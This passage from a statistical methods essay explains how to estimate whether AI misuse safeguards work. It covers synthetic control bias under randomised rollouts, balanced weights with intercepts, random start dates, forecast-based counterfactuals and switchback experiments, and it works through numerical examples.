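Suppose deployments A, B and C had past misuse rates of 2, 4 and 6 per 100,000 requests. The company picks one of them at random and switches on a classifier that has no effect. In the rollout week, a new jailbreak spreads among B's users and raises B's rate to 7. Because the classifier does nothing, the rates that week are 2, 7 and 6 whichever deployment the company picks, and any nonzero estimate of the classifier's effect is an error.

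Synthetic control sets its weights using the past rates. If the lottery draws A, no weighted average of B and C is as low as A's rate of 2, so the closest match is B alone. If it draws B, half of A plus half of C matches B's rate of 4 exactly. If it draws C, the closest match is again B alone.

| Deployment drawn | Its rate in the rollout week | Synthetic control | Synthetic control's rate | Error |
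|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B | 7 | −5 |
| B | 7 | Half A, half C | 4 | +3 |
| C | 6 | B | 7 | −1 |

The errors average −1, so a company that used this method would, on average over the lottery, find a reduction of 1 per 100,000 that did not happen. That is 20% of the three deployments' average without a safeguard, which is 5 per 100,000.

The bias comes entirely from B's jump from 4 to 7. When the lottery draws B, the jump adds 3 to the error. When it draws A or C, the jump subtracts 3, because B is then the entire synthetic control. Without the jump, the errors would have been −2, 0 and +2, which average zero. If misuse in B had instead fallen from 4 to 1, the errors would have averaged +1, and the same useless classifier would have seemed to increase misuse. An analyst therefore can't tell the direction of the bias from the past rates.

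### The weight matrix and the bias formula

In an ordinary synthetic control study, the analyst computes weights only for the deployment that received the treatment. To find the bias, the analyst also needs the weights for every deployment that the lottery could have drawn. Bottmer and colleagues collect all of these in a matrix $M$. Each row belongs to one possible draw, and each column to the deployment whose rate receives the weight. For the example, with rows and columns in the order A, B, C, it is

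$$M^{SC}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The treated deployment has a weight of 1 and the donors have their usual weights with a minus sign, so each row sums to zero. If the lottery draws deployment $i$ for week $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_i = Y_{it}(1)+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}Y_{jt}(0).$$

Subtracting the true effect, $Y_{it}(1)-Y_{it}(0)$, cancels the rate with the safeguard and leaves the error

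$$e_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{ij}Y_{jt}(0).$$

The error contains only rates without the safeguard. With equal chances, the bias is the plain average of the errors. Changing the order of the two sums gives

$$\text{Bias}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}Y_{jt}(0)\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_{ij}}_{\text{sum of column } j}.$$

A column's sum is 1, from the one draw in which that deployment is treated, minus the total weight the deployment receives as a donor in the other draws. Here A, B and C receive total donor weights of ½, 2 and ½, so their columns sum to ½, −1 and ½. The bias is therefore (½ × 2 − 7 + ½ × 6)/3 = −1, which agrees with the table.

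Bottmer and colleagues note that simple matching, in which the analyst compares each treated unit with the untreated units most like it, is generally biased in finite samples for the same reason. They also show how bad the bias can get. In their extreme case, outcomes are either 0 or 1 and the treatment does nothing. One unit is at 0 in every period. Each of the others was at 1 in a single past period, a different one for each unit, and all of them are at 1 in the treated period. If the lottery draws the constant unit, its synthetic control is an equal mix of the others and the error is −1. If it draws any other unit, the best match is the constant one, because a single 1 in a long row of zeros looks most like all zeros, and the error is +1. With $N$ units, the average error is

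$$\frac{(N-1)-1}{N}=\frac{N-2}{N}.$$

This is 0.8 with ten units and 0.96 with fifty, when the largest possible bias is 1. Adding more deployments makes this bias worse.

### Making every column sum to zero

The bias formula suggests the correction. If every column of $M$ sums to zero, the bias is zero whatever the misuse rates turn out to be in the rollout week. Each deployment then serves as a control exactly as often as it is treated. The Unbiased Synthetic Control estimator (USC) uses the weights that best fit the past among those that meet this condition:

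$$\hat M=\arg\min_M\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{T_0}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{ij}Y_{js}\Big)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad M_{ii}=1,\quad M_{ij}\le 0\ (j\neq i),\quad \sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{ij}=0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}M_{ij}=0.$$

Under the last condition, the weight B receives when the lottery draws A limits the weight B can receive when the lottery draws C, so the analyst has to fit the whole matrix together, including the rows for deployments the lottery didn't pick. Without that condition, the analyst could fit each row separately and would get standard synthetic control.

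For A, B and C, the best balanced weights are equal, so USC is the same as difference in means. The errors become 2 − 6.5 = −4.5 for A, 7 − 4 = +3 for B and 6 − 4.5 = +1.5 for C, which average zero. Equal weights match the past less closely. A's past rate of 2 is now compared with a synthetic rate of 5, instead of the 4 given by B alone, and the total squared error on the past rates rises from 8 to 18. In the rollout week, though, the root-mean-square error falls slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2, because the estimates depend less on B. If B had stayed at 4, standard synthetic control would have had the lower root-mean-square error, at 1.6 against 2.4.

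With more than three deployments, balanced weights are generally unequal. Bottmer and colleagues gave an example with four units in a 2021 presentation:

| Unit treated | Standard donor weights | Balanced donor weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 on unit 3 | 1.00 on unit 3 |
| 2 | 1.00 on unit 4 | 0.92 on unit 4, 0.08 on unit 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 on unit 1, 0.40 on unit 2, 0.15 on unit 4 | 0.62 on unit 1, 0.30 on unit 2, 0.08 on unit 4 |
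| 4 | 0.74 on unit 2, 0.24 on unit 3, 0.03 on unit 1 | 0.70 on unit 2, 0.30 on unit 1 |

Under the standard weights, unit 1 receives a total donor weight of just under 0.5, and each of the other units receives more than 1.1. The balanced weights bring every total to 1 without large changes. Some weight moves from units 3 and 4 to unit 1, and the main donor for each treated unit stays the same.

The constraint costs less as the number of deployments grows. Three deployments have three donor weights that can vary freely, and balancing leaves only one. With twelve deployments there are 120 free weights before balancing and 109 after, so the analyst can usually find a balanced set that still fits well. (All of this assumes equal chances in the lottery. With unequal chances, each row counts in proportion to the probability of its draw.)

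### The intercept

Balanced weights can leave a large gap between a deployment and its synthetic control. A's past rate was 3 below that of its equal-weights counterpart, and USC counts this long-standing gap as if the safeguard had caused it. The Modified Unbiased Synthetic Control estimator (MUSC) subtracts the gap by adding an intercept $M_{i0}$ to each row. The error for a draw of deployment $i$ becomes

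$$e_i=M_{i0}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{ij}Y_{jt}(0).$$

An intercept might seem to bring the bias back, since it adds a new term to every error. It doesn't, provided the analyst fits it by least squares along with the weights. The best-fitting intercept is then minus the average past gap:

$$M_{i0}=-\frac1{T_0}\sum_{s=1}^{T_0}\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{ij}Y_{js}.$$

Summing these over all $i$ again gives the column sums of $M$. If those are zero, the intercepts also sum to zero and cancel out of the bias. Intercepts that an analyst chose by hand might not sum to zero.

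Synthetic control with an intercept but without balanced weights, which Bottmer and colleagues call Modified Synthetic Control (MSC), is still biased when only the choice of unit is random. The table shows all four combinations of intercept and balanced weights for the three deployments.

| Weights | Intercept | Error if A | Error if B | Error if C | Average | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
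| Standard (SC) | No | −5 | +3 | −1 | −1 | 3.4 |
| Standard (MSC) | Yes | −3 | +3 | −3 | −1 | 3.0 |
| Balanced (USC) | No | −4.5 | +3 | +1.5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Balanced (equal weights) | Yes | −1.5 | +3 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.1 |

Balancing removes the bias, and the intercept reduces the typical error most. The last row uses equal weights with an intercept, which is difference-in-differences, in place of MUSC because the example has only one past rate per deployment, and any set of weights can fit a single number perfectly with an intercept. With several weeks of history, MUSC can pick out donors whose misuse rises and falls with the treated deployment's, even if its level is quite different.

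### Why the weights must not depend on the draw

The derivation of the bias assumes that $M$ is fixed and that the lottery only selects a row. This is true if the analyst fits the weights only to data from before the rollout, when no deployment has the safeguard. The past rates, and therefore the weights, are then the same whichever deployment the lottery draws. Bottmer and colleagues build this condition into their method by letting the weights for any period depend only on earlier periods.

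In their main setup the treatment lasts a single period, but a safeguard usually stays on. If the analyst refits the weights every week to all the data so far, rates that the safeguard has already changed will influence the weights. Suppose the lottery draws B and the classifier works, cutting B's rate from 7 to 3, while A and C stay at 2 and 6. Half of A plus half of C gives 4, so the first estimate is −1. The true effect is −4, so the error is +3, as before. Now the analyst refits to B's past rate of 4 and its new rate of 3. The best fit is a synthetic control at 3.5, with 62.5% of the weight on A. If all the rates stay the same the following week, the estimate shrinks to −0.5, even though the classifier works as well as it did a week earlier.

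Choosing donors after the draw causes a similar problem. Suppose an analyst plans to use equal weights but, when the lottery picks A, drops C because its misuse rate is so much higher than A's. The three possible errors are then −5, +3 and +1.5, which average about −0.2 instead of zero. Dropping C may be sensible, but the analyst has to build that decision into the full matrix before the draw and adjust the other rows to compensate. A company can prevent both problems by computing the matrix from pre-rollout data and publishing it before the lottery.

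### How accurate the estimators are on real data

Bottmer and colleagues ran their tests of imaginary treatments in US states on hours worked and unemployment as well as wages. They ran the tests for each of the last 20 years of data, fitting the weights only to earlier years, and repeated them with 10 states and with 5. The table gives the root-mean-square errors, with unemployment as a fraction of the labour force.

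| Outcome | States | Difference in means | Standard synthetic control | MUSC | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log wages | 50 | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Log wages | 10 | 0.122 | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.066 |
| Log wages | 5 | 0.144 | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| Hours | 50 | 1.197 | 0.918 | 0.903 | 0.976 |
| Hours | 10 | 1.558 | 1.045 | 0.960 | 0.982 |
| Hours | 5 | 1.380 | 1.010 | 0.944 | 0.929 |
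| Unemployment | 50 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Unemployment | 10 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Unemployment | 5 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

With 50 states, MUSC and standard synthetic control are about equally accurate. With fewer states, MUSC is more accurate for wages and hours, by as much as 28% for wages with five states. Difference-in-differences is slightly more accurate than MUSC for wages and hours with five states, and for unemployment with ten. For unemployment, all the methods are so similar in accuracy that the choice hardly matters.

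MUSC's advantage with few states may come mostly from its intercept. Standard synthetic control has no intercept, so in a small group it often can't match the highest or lowest state well. Difference-in-differences has an intercept and uses no other information about which states are similar, yet it does as well as MUSC with five states. Bottmer and colleagues don't report results for USC or MSC with 10 or 5 states. Those results would have separated the effect of the intercept from that of balancing.

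Loosening the constraints on the weights can make estimates less accurate. Bottmer and colleagues also tested a version whose weights don't have to be positive or sum to one. It can fit the past at least as closely as the other versions, but with 50 states its error was 0.076 for wages and 1.350 for hours, the latter worse than plain difference in means. The weights probably fit noise, because there are dozens of them and only 20 to 39 years of data to choose them from. Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, did well with 50 states but badly with five, where its error for wages was 0.116, about twice that of MUSC.

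The researchers then applied MUSC to the California tobacco study. Its fit before the 1988 law and its estimated effects were similar to those of standard synthetic control. They attribute this to the large number of states similar to California, which means that one more restriction barely affects the fit. A company with five deployments can't count on having enough similar ones. The study can't show that MUSC's estimate is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true effect and California wasn't chosen at random.

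### Is a small bias worth accepting?

Since a company holds only one lottery, it may care less about bias than about the total error of its estimate. The usual measure of total error is

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},$$

so an estimator with a small bias can beat an unbiased one if its variance is sufficiently lower. On this view the company should use whichever estimator has the smaller total error and not worry about the bias.

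The state data give this view some support. In the last year of the 50-state data, Bottmer and colleagues found that standard synthetic control had a bias of −0.0067 for log wages, 0.113 for hours and −0.0010 for the unemployment rate. In each case the squared bias was less than 2% of the mean squared error. Balancing can also make the total error slightly larger. Averaged over the 20 years, the error for hours was 0.866 for MSC, which is biased, and 0.903 for MUSC, which differs only in having balanced weights. For log wages, the error was 0.0510 for standard synthetic control and 0.0516 for USC.

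*Large-Sample Properties of the Synthetic Control Method under Selection on Unobservables* (2023) reports a simulation in which synthetic control's bias was negligible compared with its noise, while a standard regression version of difference-in-differences was severely biased. The result changed in another simulation with a different outcome process, where shocks faded for half of the observations and persisted for the rest. Past outcomes couldn't separate the two kinds of unit, and synthetic control was about as biased as difference-in-differences and noisier. The study covers treatments that depend on hidden differences between units, so it is only indirect evidence about random assignment.

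An unbiased estimator can also be far from the true effect in a single draw, as the earlier example with four deployments showed. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) makes the stronger point that random assignment doesn't ensure any degree of balance between the groups it actually produces, and that in a finite population it doesn't by itself narrow the range of effects consistent with the data.

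It is hard to know whether the bias is small enough to accept, because its size depends on the misuse rate the treated deployment would have had in the rollout week without the safeguard, and nobody observes that rate. Bottmer and colleagues considered estimating the bias and subtracting it, but in their simulations the bias estimates were so imprecise that the corrected estimator was unattractive.

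A close match before the rollout does not guarantee a small bias. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) compared many versions of the method on simulated data and found that a better fit to past outcomes was generally, but only weakly, associated with lower bias, with some bad exceptions. The method with the second-best fit had the lowest bias more often than the method with the best fit. For one method, fit predicted bias reasonably well under one model of the outcomes and hardly at all under another, and a researcher with real data could not tell which model applied. These simulations concern bias under a model of the outcomes, not under a lottery, but the three-deployment example has the same problem. B's past rate exactly matches half of A's plus half of C's, and the error is still 3.

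If the bias is large, balancing the weights can also reduce the total error. In Bottmer and colleagues' extreme case with ten units, standard synthetic control has a root-mean-square error of 1. The balanced weights in that case are equal, and they give an error of −1 for the constant unit and +1/9 for each of the others, which lowers the root-mean-square error to 1/3. Judging by the state data, a company that uses balanced weights loses a few percent of accuracy in ordinary weeks but gains protection against weeks when misuse suddenly changes in one heavily used donor. This is a realistic risk because a new jailbreak can spread in one language or product before it reaches the others.

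The case for unbiasedness is stronger when the people who run the study want a particular result. A safety team that has spent a year on a classifier would like to see misuse fall, and it can choose among many donor pools, past periods and outcome definitions. Spiess (2025), in *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, studies this incentive problem in ordinary experiments, where adjusting for background variables can improve precision but also lets researchers search for the specification they like. Spiess shows that requiring an unbiased estimator can align the researcher's interests with minimising mean squared error. The analysis does not cover synthetic control, but the temptation there is similar. A regulator could check in a few seconds that the columns of a published matrix sum to zero, but would find it much harder to check a claim that some bias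 is harmless.

Bias also matters more when estimates from many rollouts are combined. Suppose a company tests 20 useless classifiers in independent lotteries, each with the same misuse rates as the three-deployment example, and averages the estimates. The noise mostly cancels, but standard synthetic control's bias of −1 remains, so the average has a root-mean-square error of 1.2, compared with 0.7 with balanced weights. In practice the bias would vary in size and direction across rollouts and would partly cancel too, but it would persist if the same middling deployment kept having the fastest-growing misuse.

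*Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) offers one compromise between the two positions. It develops estimators for researchers who believe that a more restrictive method has limited bias but can't agree on the limit. It argues that these estimators can help people with different views of the right model reach agreement, which might be useful when a company and its regulator distrust each other's assumptions. For a randomised rollout, the added complexity seems hard to justify if it can recover at most a difference like that between 0.903 and 0.866.

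A company can compare the estimators on its own logs by pretending that the lottery took place in each of the past 30 weeks, say, and computing every possible error for each estimator, as Bottmer and colleagues did with the states. If MSC is far more accurate than MUSC in nearly all of those weeks, a company that only wants the best guess for internal use could reasonably choose MSC, as long as it does so before the draw. With about five deployments, difference-in-differences may offer both low bias and low error. It gives every donor the same weight, so its columns sum to zero and it is unbiased. With five states, it had the lowest or joint-lowest error of the four estimators in the table for all three outcomes.

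## What randomising the date adds

A company can pick one deployment, such as its service in Brazil, and draw its start date at random, or it can list several start dates and randomly assign them to deployments. Only the second method makes MUSC, the estimator with balanced weights, unbiased in a finite sample. Balanced weights make the errors cancel across the deployments that could have been treated, so the company has to choose at random which deployment has the safeguard.

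### Dealing out dates and drawing one date

Suppose a company has four deployments and four start dates, in weeks 5, 7, 9 and 11. A lottery assigns one date to each deployment, with all 24 possible assignments equally likely. In week 5 one deployment has the safeguard, and each of the four had a one-in-four chance of being chosen. In week 7 two deployments have it, and all six possible pairs were equally likely. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, call this a random adoption date. The number of units that start on each date is fixed, and chance decides which units they are.

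The dates on the list don't have to be random. The company can choose weeks when its engineers are free, or even a week when misuse is surging everywhere, because the comparison in each week still relies on a lottery between deployments.

Athey and Imbens also prove that, if nothing distinguishes the units beforehand, no one can tell from the data whether the dates were random. A regulator therefore can't confirm from the misuse logs that the dates were drawn by lottery, and would need to witness the draw or see a public record of it.

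Now suppose the company fixes deployment A and draws only its start week, from a set $\mathcal S$ of $K$ possible weeks. The bias is

$$\text{Bias}=\frac1K\sum_{t\in\mathcal S}\Big(M^{(t)}_{A0}+\sum_{j}M^{(t)}_{Aj}\,Y_{jt}(0)\Big),$$

where $M^{(t)}$ holds the intercepts and weights that the analyst would use if the safeguard started in week $t$. Every term comes from A's row of the matrix. MUSC makes the columns sum to zero, but that doesn't help here, because the lottery never selects the other rows.

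An invented example shows how badly this can fail. Deployments B and C have constant misuse rates of 10 and 20 per 100,000 requests. Without the safeguard, deployment A's rate starts at 20 in week 1 and rises by 2 every week. The company randomly picks week 4, 5 or 6 to start the safeguard on A. The safeguard then stays on, so the analyst can fit the synthetic control only to the weeks before it starts. Standard synthetic control puts all its weight on C, the closest donor.

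| Start week drawn | A's rate without the safeguard | Error, standard synthetic control | Error with an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26 | +6 | +4 |
| 5 | 28 | +8 | +5 |
| 6 | 30 | +10 | +6 |
| Average | 28 | +8 | +5 |

The errors are positive at every date, so their average can't be zero. Even with an intercept, a classifier that prevented 5 cases per 100,000 would, on average, appear to have no effect. MUSC has the same errors as the last column because B and C never change, so once the analyst fits an intercept, any weights on them give the same forecast.

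If the company had instead fixed the date at week 6 and drawn the deployment at random, MUSC's error would be +6 for A, −3 for B and −3 for C. Drawing A would still give a large error, but the errors would average zero across the three equally likely draws.

Divergence of this kind also makes error bounds less reliable. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) reports simulations with 14 donors and an error bound based on the method's errors for those donors. The bound covered the true value 96% of the time when the treated unit grew like the donors, but 57% of the time when it grew 1.5 points a year more slowly than the slowest donor.

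### Which estimators are unbiased under which lottery

Bottmer and colleagues worked out the bias of four versions of synthetic control when the treated unit, the treated period or both are chosen at random. SC is the standard version, MSC adds an intercept, USC adds balanced weights, and MUSC adds both. The table lists the versions that are guaranteed to be unbiased under each kind of lottery. SC has no such guarantee under any of them.

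| What the lottery decides | With a limited number of weeks | With many weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deployment | USC and MUSC | USC and MUSC |
| Only the date | None | MSC and MUSC |
| The deployment and the date | USC and MUSC | MSC, USC and MUSC |

With a limited number of weeks, a random date alone makes none of the four unbiased. Adding a random date to a random choice of deployment changes nothing, since USC and MUSC are the unbiased versions either way. For a company with a year of weekly data, the guarantee of unbiasedness comes entirely from choosing the deployment at random.

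Randomising the date helps when the history is long, but only if the estimator includes an intercept. Without an intercept, any lasting gap between A and its donors stays in the estimate, whichever week is drawn and however long the history. With one, the estimator resembles a regression of A's rate on the donors' rates and an indicator for the safeguard, and under random assignment the bias of such regressions disappears as the number of observations grows.

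What a random date adds when there are many weeks depends on two conditions. First, long-run averages and covariances have to settle down, which they don't if A keeps pulling away. Second, the treatment has to last only one period. Bottmer and colleagues can therefore fit the weights to periods both before and after it, as they do in their analysis of random dates, though not in their tests on state data. In the example above, a one-week safeguard would let the analyst fit an intercept to the other five weeks. The errors would then range from −6 if the lottery drew week 1 to +6 if it drew week 6, and would average zero. If the safeguard stays on, the analyst can't fit the intercept to later weeks, so there are no negative errors to offset the positive ones.

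### Past fit as a guide to the rollout week

Choosing the rollout week at random gives the analyst a reason to trust past fit. Synthetic control weights comparison deployments to match the treated one in other weeks, and assumes the same weights will work in the rollout week. That assumption is doubtful if the company launches a classifier because a new jailbreak is spreading, since the jailbreak may also change how misuse in different deployments moves together. Drawing the week by lot makes it a random sample from the weeks under study.

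Bottmer and colleagues use this to justify the least-squares criterion. With $N$ deployments and $T$ weeks, and with both the deployment and the week random, the expected squared error is

$$\frac1{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(M_{i0t}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_{ijt}Y_{jt}(0)\Big)^2.$$

The analyst cannot compute the squared error for the treated deployment in the rollout week, but can compute it for the untreated weeks. When the rollout date is random, those weeks are comparable to the rollout week, so minimising past squared error is a sensible way to minimise the expected error of the estimate.

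They also show that with many periods (here, weeks) and a randomly chosen treated period, the synthetic control estimate's expected squared error is no larger than that of difference in means. Difference in means is the special case with equal weights and no intercept, so the weights that minimise squared error over all weeks do at least as well as equal weights over those weeks. A randomly drawn week is on average like the others, so the result also holds in expectation for the treated week. With only a few weeks, the weights may fit noise and the guarantee doesn't apply.

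Randomly choosing the deployment doesn't provide this protection. In the extreme case with ten units described earlier, standard synthetic control had three times the root-mean-square error of difference in means, because nearly every unit jumped in the treated period. A date drawn from the ten periods would have fallen in that period only a tenth of the time.

### Synthetic control as "follow the leader"

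Chen (2022), in *Synthetic Control as Online Linear Regression*, proves a guarantee for random dates without assuming a model of the outcomes. The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of forecasters who make a prediction, see the result and then predict again.

An analyst forecasting A's misuse rate every week as a weighted average of the donors' rates could use whichever weights would have had the smallest total squared error so far. Computer scientists call this rule "follow the leader". Synthetic control is the same rule, because for a start date in week $S$ it uses the weights that fit best in weeks 1 to $S-1$. A real analyst applies it once, at the actual start date, but the calculation can cover every date the lottery might have drawn.

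Regret is the rule's total squared error minus that of the best fixed weights, which someone could choose only after seeing every week. With $N$ now the number of donors and all outcomes scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Chen shows that

$$\frac1T\sum_{S=1}^{T}\big(Y_{1S}(0)-\hat Y_{1S}\big)^2-\min_{w}\frac1T\sum_{S=1}^{T}\Big(Y_{1S}(0)-\sum_{j}w_jY_{jS}(0)\Big)^2\ \le\ \frac{16N\big(\log(\sqrt N\,T)+1\big)}{T}.$$

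The right-hand side is of order $N\log T/T$, so it shrinks towards zero as the history grows. If every week is equally likely to be the start date, the left-hand side is the extra expected squared error from not knowing the best weights in advance. The bound holds even if an adversary who knows the analyst's method chooses all the misuse rates to make that method fail. This is useful for misuse data because some of the people whose behaviour it records are adversaries.

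The bound is loose at the scale of a real rollout. With five donors and 52 weeks, it is about 8.9, but no squared error can exceed 4 when outcomes lie between −1 and 1. The bound drops below 4 only after 135 weeks. Synthetic control may do far better than its worst case, but a company can't use the theorem to guarantee that after one year.

The guarantee is also only relative to the best fixed weights. In the example where A pulls away from B and C, synthetic control and the best fixed weights both put everything on C, so regret over weeks 4 to 6 is zero even though synthetic control's errors average +8. Low regret implies small errors only if some fixed blend of donors would have tracked A well.

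Chen's result covers only the first week of the safeguard. An analyst who estimates the effect in week 8 is forecasting eight steps ahead, and feedback arrives too late for follow-the-leader to correct its weights. The result also depends on using squared error. With absolute error, follow-the-leader may do no better than always forecasting zero.

The dates needn't be equally likely, but uneven odds weaken the guarantee. If no week has a probability above $C/T$, the expected squared error is at most $C$ times the sum of the best fixed weights' average error and the regret term. A company needs some data from before the launch, so it might pick the date with equal probability from the last 13 weeks of a 52-week panel. That makes $C=4$, and the bound is four times as large as when all 52 weeks are equally likely.

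Chen suggests a variant for analysts who would otherwise use difference-in-differences. They subtract the average of a deployment's earlier rates from its rate each week, then fit synthetic control to the differences. On average over start dates, this variant does almost as well as difference-in-differences with the best fixed weights. Ordinary difference-in-differences has no such guarantee, because its equal weights never adapt to the data.

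### A safeguard launched everywhere at once

Randomising the start date doesn't create untreated deployments to serve as donors. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced changes on 15 August 2025 that took effect on 15 September. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including through cloud providers and resellers. If a company launches a safeguard for all users on one date like this, it has no untreated deployment left after that date, so neither MUSC nor any other version of synthetic control can be used.

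The analyst then has to forecast what misuse would have been from its own past. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, do this separately for each unit and average the gaps between outcomes and forecasts. For $n$ deployments, $h$ weeks after a launch in week $t_0$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{FAT}}_h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Y_{i,t_0+h}-\hat Y_{i,t_0+h}(0)\Big).$$

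The forecasts only need to be right on average, so individual ones can be too high or too low. Simple time trends fitted to each unit's past achieve this for many kinds of process, including random walks. If misuse follows a fixed trend, the fitted curve has to be flexible enough to match it.

The method fails if an unforeseeable shock hits every deployment after the launch. Take the four deployments from the first example, whose misuse averaged 27 per 100,000 before a new trick raised it to 36.75. Suppose the company had switched on the classifier in all four that week, and it had cut misuse by 40%, to 22.05. A forecast of no change gives an estimated effect of −4.95, but the true effect is −14.7. Adding deployments wouldn't help, because they would all share the shock.

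*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) reports one set of simulations in which spillovers from a policy reached every county, leaving no clean control group. Two forecasting methods recovered a true effect of 5.93 with average biases below 0.1. But their estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is a large error for the spillover effect of 0.94 in the same simulations.

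Drawing the global launch date at random removes one source of bias. Companies tend to launch safeguards when misuse is spiking, and spikes often fade by themselves, so even a useless safeguard may seem to work. A random date doesn't depend on whether misuse is spiking. But the company draws only one date, and a jailbreak that appears the same week may still distort the estimate.

Botosaru and colleagues propose two remedies for shared shocks. One is to track an outcome that the shock affects and the policy doesn't. For a classifier that covers only biology, that outcome could be cybersecurity misuse, if the same trick works equally well for both kinds of misuse. The other is to find a control group that faces the shock without the treatment.

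A company can create a comparison group by delaying a safeguard in some cases. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes how the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure the effect of enforcement. The delay lasts at most 28 days, and Meta never delays enforcement on severe violations such as child exploitation imagery. An AI company could similarly withhold a new classifier from one low-risk product, or from a random sample of accounts, for four weeks.

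If a provider can't hold back a region, randomising accounts may still show whether a filter changes what people do. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood platform Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Reducing the visibility of offensive content had no significant effect on site visits or on how much people posted, including offensive posts. Accounts on an AI service have the interference problems discussed earlier, so a null result there would be harder to interpret.

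The company can often put a new usage policy into effect everywhere on one date and start the classifiers that enforce it on a random date in each region. This design measures the effect of enforcement once the policy exists, which may be what the company most wants to know. It can't measure the effect of announcing the policy.

### Switching a safeguard on and off

Random timing within a single deployment can give an unbiased estimate if the company randomises many times. In a switchback experiment, the company repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether a safeguard is on or off until the next toss. Ride-hailing companies use this design to test prices across a whole city without interference between drivers.

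Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that a treatment affects outcomes for at most $m$ further periods, which they call the carry-over. They use only those weeks in which the safeguard has been continuously on, or continuously off, for the current week and the $m$ before it. The estimator divides each such outcome by the probability of that history:

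$$\hat\tau=\frac1{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left(\frac{Y_t\,\mathbf 1\{\text{on from }t-m\text{ to }t\}}{\Pr(\text{on from }t-m\text{ to }t)}-\frac{Y_t\,\mathbf 1\{\text{off from }t-m\text{ to }t\}}{\Pr(\text{off from }t-m\text{ to }t)}\right).$$

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator needs no donors or model of misuse to be unbiased, but it can be very noisy. Suppose weekly misuse is 27 with a classifier and 45 without it, there is no carry-over, and the company tosses a fair coin in each of two weeks to decide whether the classifier is on. The estimate is then total misuse in the weeks with the classifier on minus total misuse in the weeks with it off. This gives −18, the true effect, if the classifier is on in exactly one week, +54 if it is on in both, and −90 if it is off in both. The average over the four equally likely results is −18.

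More tosses reduce the noise by giving more independent draws, but if the company switches too often, few weeks are free of carry-over from an earlier switch. Bojinov and colleagues find that the design that does best in the worst case tosses about once every $m$ periods, where $m$ is the length of the carry-over, with first and last blocks twice as long. For 12 weeks and a two-week carry-over, the tosses come in weeks 1, 5, 7 and 9. In their simulations with 120 periods and a two-period carry-over, the estimate of a true effect of 3 still had a standard error of about 2.8.

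Overestimating how long the carry-over lasts makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, while underestimating it changes what the estimate measures. In the same simulations, analysts who assumed one period instead of two would have estimated an effect of about 2 instead of 3. To work out how long the carry-over lasts, Bojinov and colleagues suggest running the experiment for more than 100 times the carry-over's length, which is almost four years for a two-week carry-over.

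Many safeguards are designed to have effects that last long after they are switched off. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduced interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the warnings come with a 24-hour pause in access to ChatGPT, and that repeated violations may lead to account closure. Closed accounts stay closed when the safeguard is switched off. If misuse would be 45 without the safeguard, earlier bans might hold it at 35 in the "off" weeks. Comparing that with 27 in the "on" weeks would show a fall of 8, when the true effect is 18.

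*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) studies carry-over that fades gradually and never quite disappears. The error of a standard switchback then shrinks no faster than $T^{-1/3}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ without carry-over, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many weeks instead of four. The analyst can avoid most of this loss by discarding a few periods after each switch, known as a burn-in. However, the model excludes effects that accumulate or persist. Permanent bans do both, and so does knowledge of how to get round a classifier, because people who learn a bypass in one "on" week still have it in the next.

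*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists conditions that may make switchbacks unsuitable, including significant carry-over, complex interactions across users or regions, and rapidly changing systems. Misuse of AI models often involves all three.

The safety problem with switchbacks is at least as serious. If fair coin flips decide when a working safeguard is on, it is off for half of the experiment on average, and the company is deliberately exposing people to harm it knows how to prevent. Attackers who notice the pattern can wait for the "off" weeks. A staggered rollout also leaves some deployments unprotected for a time, but it never removes protection from one that already has it. Meta's rule of never delaying enforcement would prohibit switchbacks for severe misuse.

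Switchback experiments are easier to defend when they compare two versions of a classifier, such as an old and a new threshold, because some protection is always on. False refusals are a good outcome to measure in such a test, because they depend mostly on the current threshold and probably carry over very little. A company with several products can randomise each product's schedule separately and pool the results, as Bojinov and colleagues recommend. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) also balances the schedules across units, which improves precision while allowing for carry-over.

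## Random start dates across many regions and products

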